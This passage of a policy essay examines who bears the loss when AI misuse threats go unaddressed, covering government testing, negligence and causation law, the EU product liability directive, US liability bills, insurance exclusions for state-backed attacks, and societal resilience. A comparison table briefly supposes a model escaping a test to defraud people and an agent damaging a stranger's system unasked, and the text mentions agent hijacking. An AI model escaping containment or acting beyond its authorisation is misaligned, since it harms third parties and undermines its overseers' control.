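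Agreements to test, research and advise are real commitments, but they concern the model and don't include guarding a developer's servers or pursuing a weapons team. When testers find a problem, they normally leave the developer to fix it. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way to take control of its ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw within one business day.

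Government testers could still help to transfer responsibility for a threat to someone else. To judge whether its model would add to what a foreign programme can already do, a developer needs to know that programme's capabilities, and the testers may have access to classified information about them. If the testers concluded that the model would add something, they would know which agency to tell. That agency could then accept or refuse the responsibility before the developer released the model.

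### Approval and blocking powers

A law that required the government's approval before a release, or let it block a dangerous model, would go further than voluntary testing. If the government found a misuse argument unconvincing, it could refuse permission until the developer strengthened its safeguards, much as a railway hazard goes back to the proposer when nobody agrees to take it on.

A regulator's approval of an AI model would not by itself mean that the government had accepted the remaining threats. The AEC could have refused permits for the Turkey Point reactors, and its staff, an independent committee and a hearing board reviewed the design. The AEC then approved the reactors without considering enemy attack, and the court found nothing wrong with that. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model after examining only the adversaries its rules required it to examine.

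Another limit on a power to block is that it works only before release, or while the model stays on servers the developer controls. If a foreign service has already copied the weights, the regulator has nobody to send the order to. The remaining work then falls to intelligence agencies and police, which may not be part of the regulator.

An approval law could also draw on the nuclear rules. It could require a public authority to set the level of adversary that a developer must withstand and to record its reasons for excluding anyone stronger, as the IAEA recommends. For each stronger group, it could require the name of the agency in charge and that agency's written answer on whether it will deal with the group. If the agency refused, the regulator would have to decide whether to approve the model knowing that nobody had agreed to do so.

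## Who bears the loss when nobody has accepted the threat

When nobody has agreed to deal with a threat and an attack succeeds, the victims bear the loss first. They may be patients at a hospital whose computers have stopped working, or train passengers who breathed in a toxin, and most of them have never had a contract with an AI company. A court may then order somebody else to pay for part of the loss, or an insurer may have agreed to cover it. Society may also have reduced the harm by spending money on protection before the attack.

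### Suing over somebody else's crime

The attacker is the obvious person to sue but rarely has the money to pay. If a foreign state was behind the attack, its legal immunity may also block the claim. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American alleged that the Ethiopian government had put spyware on his home computer. A US appeals court dismissed the case on immunity grounds because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. A victim may therefore sue the developer instead, which has assets and a fixed address.

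To win a negligence case in the United States, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. The developer can reply that a criminal caused it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a careless defendant is usually not treated as the legal cause of harm from someone else's deliberate crime. This changes if the defendant should have realised that it was creating an opportunity for that kind of crime. For example, a house-sitter who leaves the front door open all weekend could still be liable for a burglary.

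Courts have applied these principles to terrorism with different results. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued a company that made ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the bomb, arguing that it could have sold a version harder to detonate. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), an appeals court held that the bombers' crime broke the causal link between the company's conduct and the victims' injuries. But in 2003 a federal judge let victims of the 11 September attacks proceed with claims against airlines, airport security companies and Boeing. Airlines screen passengers largely to prevent hijackings, and the judge considered a deliberate crash one of the dangers that screening was meant to address.

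An AI developer that runs classifiers against biological weapons looks more like the airline, because it has built a defence against a particular crime. The same developer looks more like the fertiliser company when a burglar uses its chatbot to plan a driving route.

A published misuse argument can strengthen a victim's case. A developer that has listed "well-resourced teams" among the adversaries its safeguards may not stop would struggle to tell a court that it never expected an attack by one. This gives developers a reason to list fewer exclusions, though leaving a threat out protects them only partly, since courts also consider what a defendant should have known. The victim still has to show that the developer could reasonably have done more. If the attacker was a leading intelligence service, the developer could cite RAND's view that adequate security for model weights was not yet possible.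 The victim might answer that the developer should then not have built a model whose theft would be so dangerous.

### Showing that the model made the difference

Even a careless developer is normally liable only if its carelessness caused the harm. Let p₀ and p₁ again be an attacker's chance of success without and with the model. If the model never hinders an attack, the probability that it made the difference to a successful one is

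(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. On these figures alone, the victim meets that standard only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success.

In the earlier example, the invented expert teams had a 5% chance of success without the model and 8% with it. The model would have made the difference in 37.5% of their successful attacks, so every victim could lose in court even though three in eight of those attacks would have failed without it. For the novices, whose chance rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, the share is about 17%.

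A victim doesn't need to rely on averages if logs of the attack show that the attacker was stuck for months until the model solved the problem. The developer usually holds those logs, but they may not exist if the attacker ran a stolen or downloaded copy. Some courts also accept that a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm when several causes were each enough to cause it.

No reported ruling appears to have decided whether a frontier developer must compensate a stranger for a crime that a user deliberately committed with its model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims that a chatbot's design had contributed to her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for those claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Because the son was himself the user, the case did not test whether another person's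 crime would break the causal link between the app's design and the harm. A suit filed against OpenAI in December 2025 comes closer to that question because it concerns a ChatGPT user who killed his mother.

Victims can have even less success against a public body. In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey 68% responsible for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The Port Authority's security planners had warned eight years before the attack that somebody could leave a car bomb in the garage. New York's highest court overturned the result in 2011, holding that the agency was immune because it had been acting as a government when it decided how to protect the site. If a developer leaves a threat to the state, victims may therefore have nobody to sue, even if officials knew of the danger.

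### What the EU directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so models already on the market by then stay under the older rules. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the date as 9 December, the wording before a correction in May 2026.

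Under the directive, a manufacturer owes the victim no less when a third party's act, even a crime, combines with a defect to cause the damage. A developer whose defective safeguard let a poisoner through would owe full compensation and could then try to recover some of it from the poisoner.

A contract cannot limit or disclaim this liability towards the injured person either, although the indemnity clauses in developers' terms can still determine which company ends up paying.

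These rules help only after the victim has shown that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider the uses the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and misuse by a novice is easy to foresee when the developer has built classifiers to stop it. It is less clear that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

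A developer could also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. The EU's top court took a similar view under the old rules in 2021, when it held that printing a harmful health tip about grated horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. But unlike a newspaper column, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot's answer is produced by software in response to a particular request. A court could find the software defective even if it would not call the answer a product.

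The directive also leaves out many losses from AI misuse. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work at all. It compensates only harm to individuals, so a company whose factory stops after a cyberattack has no claim under it. Someone tricked into sending money to a criminal probably has no claim either, because the fraud took their money without damaging anything.

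Stolen weights create another gap, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market. A developer could use this defence if a thief copied a model before its release. The directive excludes free and open-source software only when someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity, so a company that gives away weights as part of its business may still be liable. Another company that substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer.

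The directive gives victims some help with proof. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective, though the developer can try to rebut this. A claimant might obtain the unpublished parts of a misuse argument this way, including any discussion of the adversary who caused the harm.

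If nobody liable can pay, member states may set up or use a compensation scheme, preferably without public money. They do not have to, so the victim may still bear some of the loss.

### A shield for developers and a bill about unintended actions

American proposals differ sharply over how much developers should pay. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let developers seek certification from private bodies that a government commission licenses and oversees. These bodies would set safety and security standards and audit each developer once a year. A certified developer would be protected from all tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm) over misuse by other people, but would lose that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

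Ball compares AI to other technologies that much of society depends on. Victims of a telephone scam cannot sue the telephone company, and nobody sues an electricity supplier because a customer misused its electricity. Ball adds that foreseeability is a poor limit on liability for AI, because almost any human act involves intelligence, so it is hard to say which misuse an AI's maker could not have foreseen.

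The telephone comparison is weaker for a developer that screens conversations. Telephone companies do not normally monitor calls for fraud and cut them off, but Anthropic uses classifiers to detect requests about biological weapons and block some of them. A court could examine this screening as a specific precaution, much as courts examined airport screening.

Ball has a better argument about the cost of lawsuits. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in American tort cases, while the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, victims receive about 85%. But that scheme pays people who give up some of their right to sue, and none of the seven parts of Ball's outline creates a fund for victims of AI misuse. The audits might prevent some attacks, which would be better than compensating for them, but anyone hurt in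 an attack that the audits failed to prevent would get nothing from them.

A reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, objected to this result in an earlier debate over a California bill. The reader pointed out that if a careless developer does not pay for a bystander's injury, the bystander bears the loss, even though they never agreed to anything.

The SAFE AI Act is a federal proposal from two Democrats and one Republican in Congress. They released an outline in November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a discussion draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties for violations, which punish a company but don't compensate anyone. The liability terms came with the draft, which would make developers liable for unintended actions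 their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The draft and Ball's proposal mostly concern different harms:

| What happens to a third party | Ball's proposal, if the developer is certified | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| A user deliberately gets a model's help with a crime | Protects the developer unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | Unclear: the user intended the act, although the developer did not |
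| A model escapes from a test and defrauds people | Leaves the developer open to a claim | Makes the developer liable |
| An AI agent damages a stranger's system when nobody asked it to | Leaves the developer open to a claim, because nobody misused the agent | Makes the developer liable |
| A criminal hijacks another company's agent | Probably protects the developer, because this is misuse by somebody else | Arguably makes the developer liable, because neither it nor the agent's owner intended the act |

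The first row describes the threats that misuse arguments exclude, and the SAFE AI Act's wording is least certain there. If "unintended" means unintended by anyone, the draft does not help the victim of a deliberate poisoning. A legislature could pass both proposals without much contradiction. Developers would then pay when their models misbehave, while victims of human criminals would have to prove gross negligence or worse against a certified developer.

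Other American proposals would make lawsuits easier. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would do so for third parties harmed by AI agents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks, has written a model state law that would go further for catastrophic harm by not requiring victims to prove negligence, a defect or "absence of human control". A developer therefore could not escape liability by showing that a criminal had been directing the model. According to the institute's summary, the law would also void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer.

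The Institute for Law & AI argues that such strict liability is justified because it only makes developers pay for harm they cause. Courts would no longer have to decide whether the developer was careless, but they might still have to decide whether the attack would have succeeded anyway. A developer also cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance against emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. A serious biological attack could cost many times $300 million.

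### Insurance against attacks by states

Victims can sometimes claim on their own insurance without proving that a developer did anything wrong. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies worldwide. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck, which was probably not a target, estimated its loss at $1.4 billion.

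Merck had property insurance that covered damage to its computers and data, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, holding that the exclusion required some involvement of military action, which did not include an attack on a company that supplied accounting software. About $700 million was still in dispute. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

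Merck's insurers had in effect insured it against a foreign military without intending to. Insurers have since rewritten many policies. In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from specialist cyber policies starting or renewed from 31 March 2023.

Lloyd's requires insurers to exclude at least losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. This exclusion would not normally apply to a spy who copies one company's designs, but it might apply to an attack that shut down a national payment system. Individual insurers can exclude more.

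Private insurance is unlikely to cover losses from the worst AI misuse, for the same reason Lloyd's gave for the rule. Insurers can pay for one burnt factory out of the premiums from thousands of others because factories rarely burn at the same time. A cyberattack can hit thousands of policyholders at once, leaving the insurer with more claims than it can pay.

The largest state-backed attacks can fall outside both a developer's misuse argument and the victim's insurance. The developer and the insurer may each have sound reasons for excluding them, and each can do so without knowing about the other's decision. A hospital could learn of the insurer's exclusion from its own policy, but it would have to find the developer's safety documents to learn of the developer's exclusion.

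The exclusion also makes it matter who attributes an attack. Lloyd's told insurers to set out how they and their customers would agree on whether a state was responsible. When Anthropic announced that China had backed the hacking campaign it discovered in 2025, it was helping potential victims understand the danger. After a larger attack, a similar statement might help an insurer argue that it didn't have to pay the victims' claims.

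### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Insurers have also begun to write exclusions specifically for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for some types of professional and management liability. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time.

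These exclusions mainly affect companies that face claims from others. Suppose the company behind the homework app in the earlier example loses a $20 million lawsuit because it ignored a user who was planning an attack. If its insurer has excluded AI and the company has $2 million in assets, the victims may recover only a tenth of their award, even if a usage policy makes deployers answerable for their users.

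Some insurers have instead begun to cover AI losses. Armilla, a specialist company, has sold cover through Lloyd's since 2025 for losses when an AI tool performs badly. Insuring a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices is very different from insuring against a weapons attack, but any insurer that covers AI has a reason to inspect how its customers use it. The insurer could require a deployer to keep its classifiers on, much as property insurers require sprinklers.

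### Whether a government pays instead

Under a law passed in 2002, the US Treasury pays 80% of an insurer's covered losses above a deductible after a large enough terrorist attack. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that specialist cyber policies could qualify for this coverage.

Two features keep this scheme from filling the gap. The Treasury must first certify that the attackers were trying to coerce civilians or influence government policy, which may not be true of a criminal gang or a spy. It has never certified any attack. The scheme also shares only losses that insurers have covered, so the Treasury pays nothing if a policy validly excludes a state-backed attack. The scheme's current authority expires at the end of 2027.

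Governments sometimes give financial help after an attack. Within two weeks of the 11 September attacks, Congress created a fund that eventually paid about $7 billion to injured people and the families of the dead, most of whom gave up their right to sue the airlines. In September 2025 the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover after a cyberattack stopped its factories for weeks. The guarantee helped the carmaker and its suppliers survive but did not cover the loss, because the carmaker would have to repay the loan.

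Such rescues depend on politics. A carmaker that supports tens of thousands of jobs gets a minister's attention, while fifty small clinics that lose their records in the same month may not. Because nobody promised the help beforehand, victims cannot plan on it, and a developer cannot count it as a transfer of the threat to the state.

### Spending in advance

Compensation also cannot bring back the dead, so there is good reason to reduce the damage beforehand. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, which they define as lowering the expected harm from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. They expect adaptation to become more important as more developers can build advanced models, because restricting each model becomes harder and blocks beneficial uses.

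Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds of measure. A government can *avoid* harmful use, for example by making it a crime. A potential victim can *defend* itself so that an attempt does less initial harm. Society can *remedy* the harm before it spreads. For an attack on a water company, defence might mean disconnecting the pumps from the internet, and remedy might mean keeping enough bottled water for three days. They recommend repeatedly assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out.

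Unlike safeguards in a model, adaptation works without anyone having to classify the adversary. In the earlier invented example, novices and expert teams together carried out 0.52 successful attacks a year, of which the model added 0.17. Preventing the model from helping anyone would remove those 0.17. If every attack did the same damage, a measure that halved the damage from all of them would reduce harm as much as preventing 0.26 attacks a year. It would also work against attackers who used another company's model or none at all.

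*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes a related case for putting the main defences against misuse downstream of the model. A model asked to write a persuasive e-mail has no information about whether the message is for marketing or fraud, but an e-mail provider can see that a new sender has written to 50,000 strangers and linked to a fake login page. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and calls for institutional reform.

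The e-mail example is persuasive because the downstream defender sees more than the developer does, has the means to act and already runs a filter for millions of people. The argument extends to other kinds of misuse only where such a defender exists.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's abilities. That is a reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy overnight, but it also means defenders may be slow to adapt. A hospital may need three years to replace old equipment, while a criminal gang of four can adopt a new model over a weekend. The developer's safeguards may have to protect the hospital until it has replaced that equipment.

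### Who pays for resilience, and who has heard

Governments can meet resistance when they ask potential victims to defend themselves, as happened with American water suppliers. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, and two associations representing water suppliers joined them, arguing partly that small suppliers could not afford the work. The EPA withdrew the instruction that October.

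The water suppliers knew about the threat, but many could not easily pay for protection, and their representatives refused to accept the duty. The EPA reported in May 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September violated basic legal requirements on assessing risks and planning for emergencies. Some still used default passwords. Many American water suppliers serve a few thousand people or fewer, so even modest spending on security can noticeably raise charges.

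Some funding for resilience exists. Britain's AI Security Institute announced £8.5 million in 2024 for research on protecting society from AI risks. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to health and technical work on AI resilience, but did not say how it would divide the sum. Both funders choose which projects to support, so a water supplier is not entitled to a share just because a developer's misuse argument relies on the supplier's defences.

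Governments can also stop funding protection. Thousands of American state and local bodies received cyber warnings and security services through a centre that the federal government had long subsidised. The government ended that support in September 2025, and the centre began charging for membership. Towns that don't pay may lose warnings they used to get for free.

Developers have little reason to pay for protecting potential victims. If one developer buys a hospital better security, the hospital is also safer from attackers who use other developers' models, even though those developers paid nothing. A levy on all frontier developers would avoid this problem, but a government would have to impose it and decide which potential victims should receive the money.

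Potential victims have mostly heard general warnings. A water engineer may know that AI is making hackers faster, but not that one developer has excluded state-backed teams from its misuse argument, or that another has lowered its damage estimate because it believes infrastructure has improved. If asked, the engineer could at least dispute whether infrastructure has improved.

Since October 2024, British payment companies have generally had to reimburse people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer within the United Kingdom, up to £85,000 per claim. The company that sent the money and the one that received it split the cost equally. The rule applies whether the criminal cloned a relative's voice with AI or simply lied on the phone. Banks can delay suspicious payments and close criminals' accounts, and they save on reimbursements when they do.

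Parliament and the regulator imposed this duty without needing each bank's consent, but they chose companies that could both act and pay. Such a company is much harder to find for an engineered virus. Hospitals treat the patients, insurers may exclude the event, and no one can ask the future patients for consent because no one knows who they will be.
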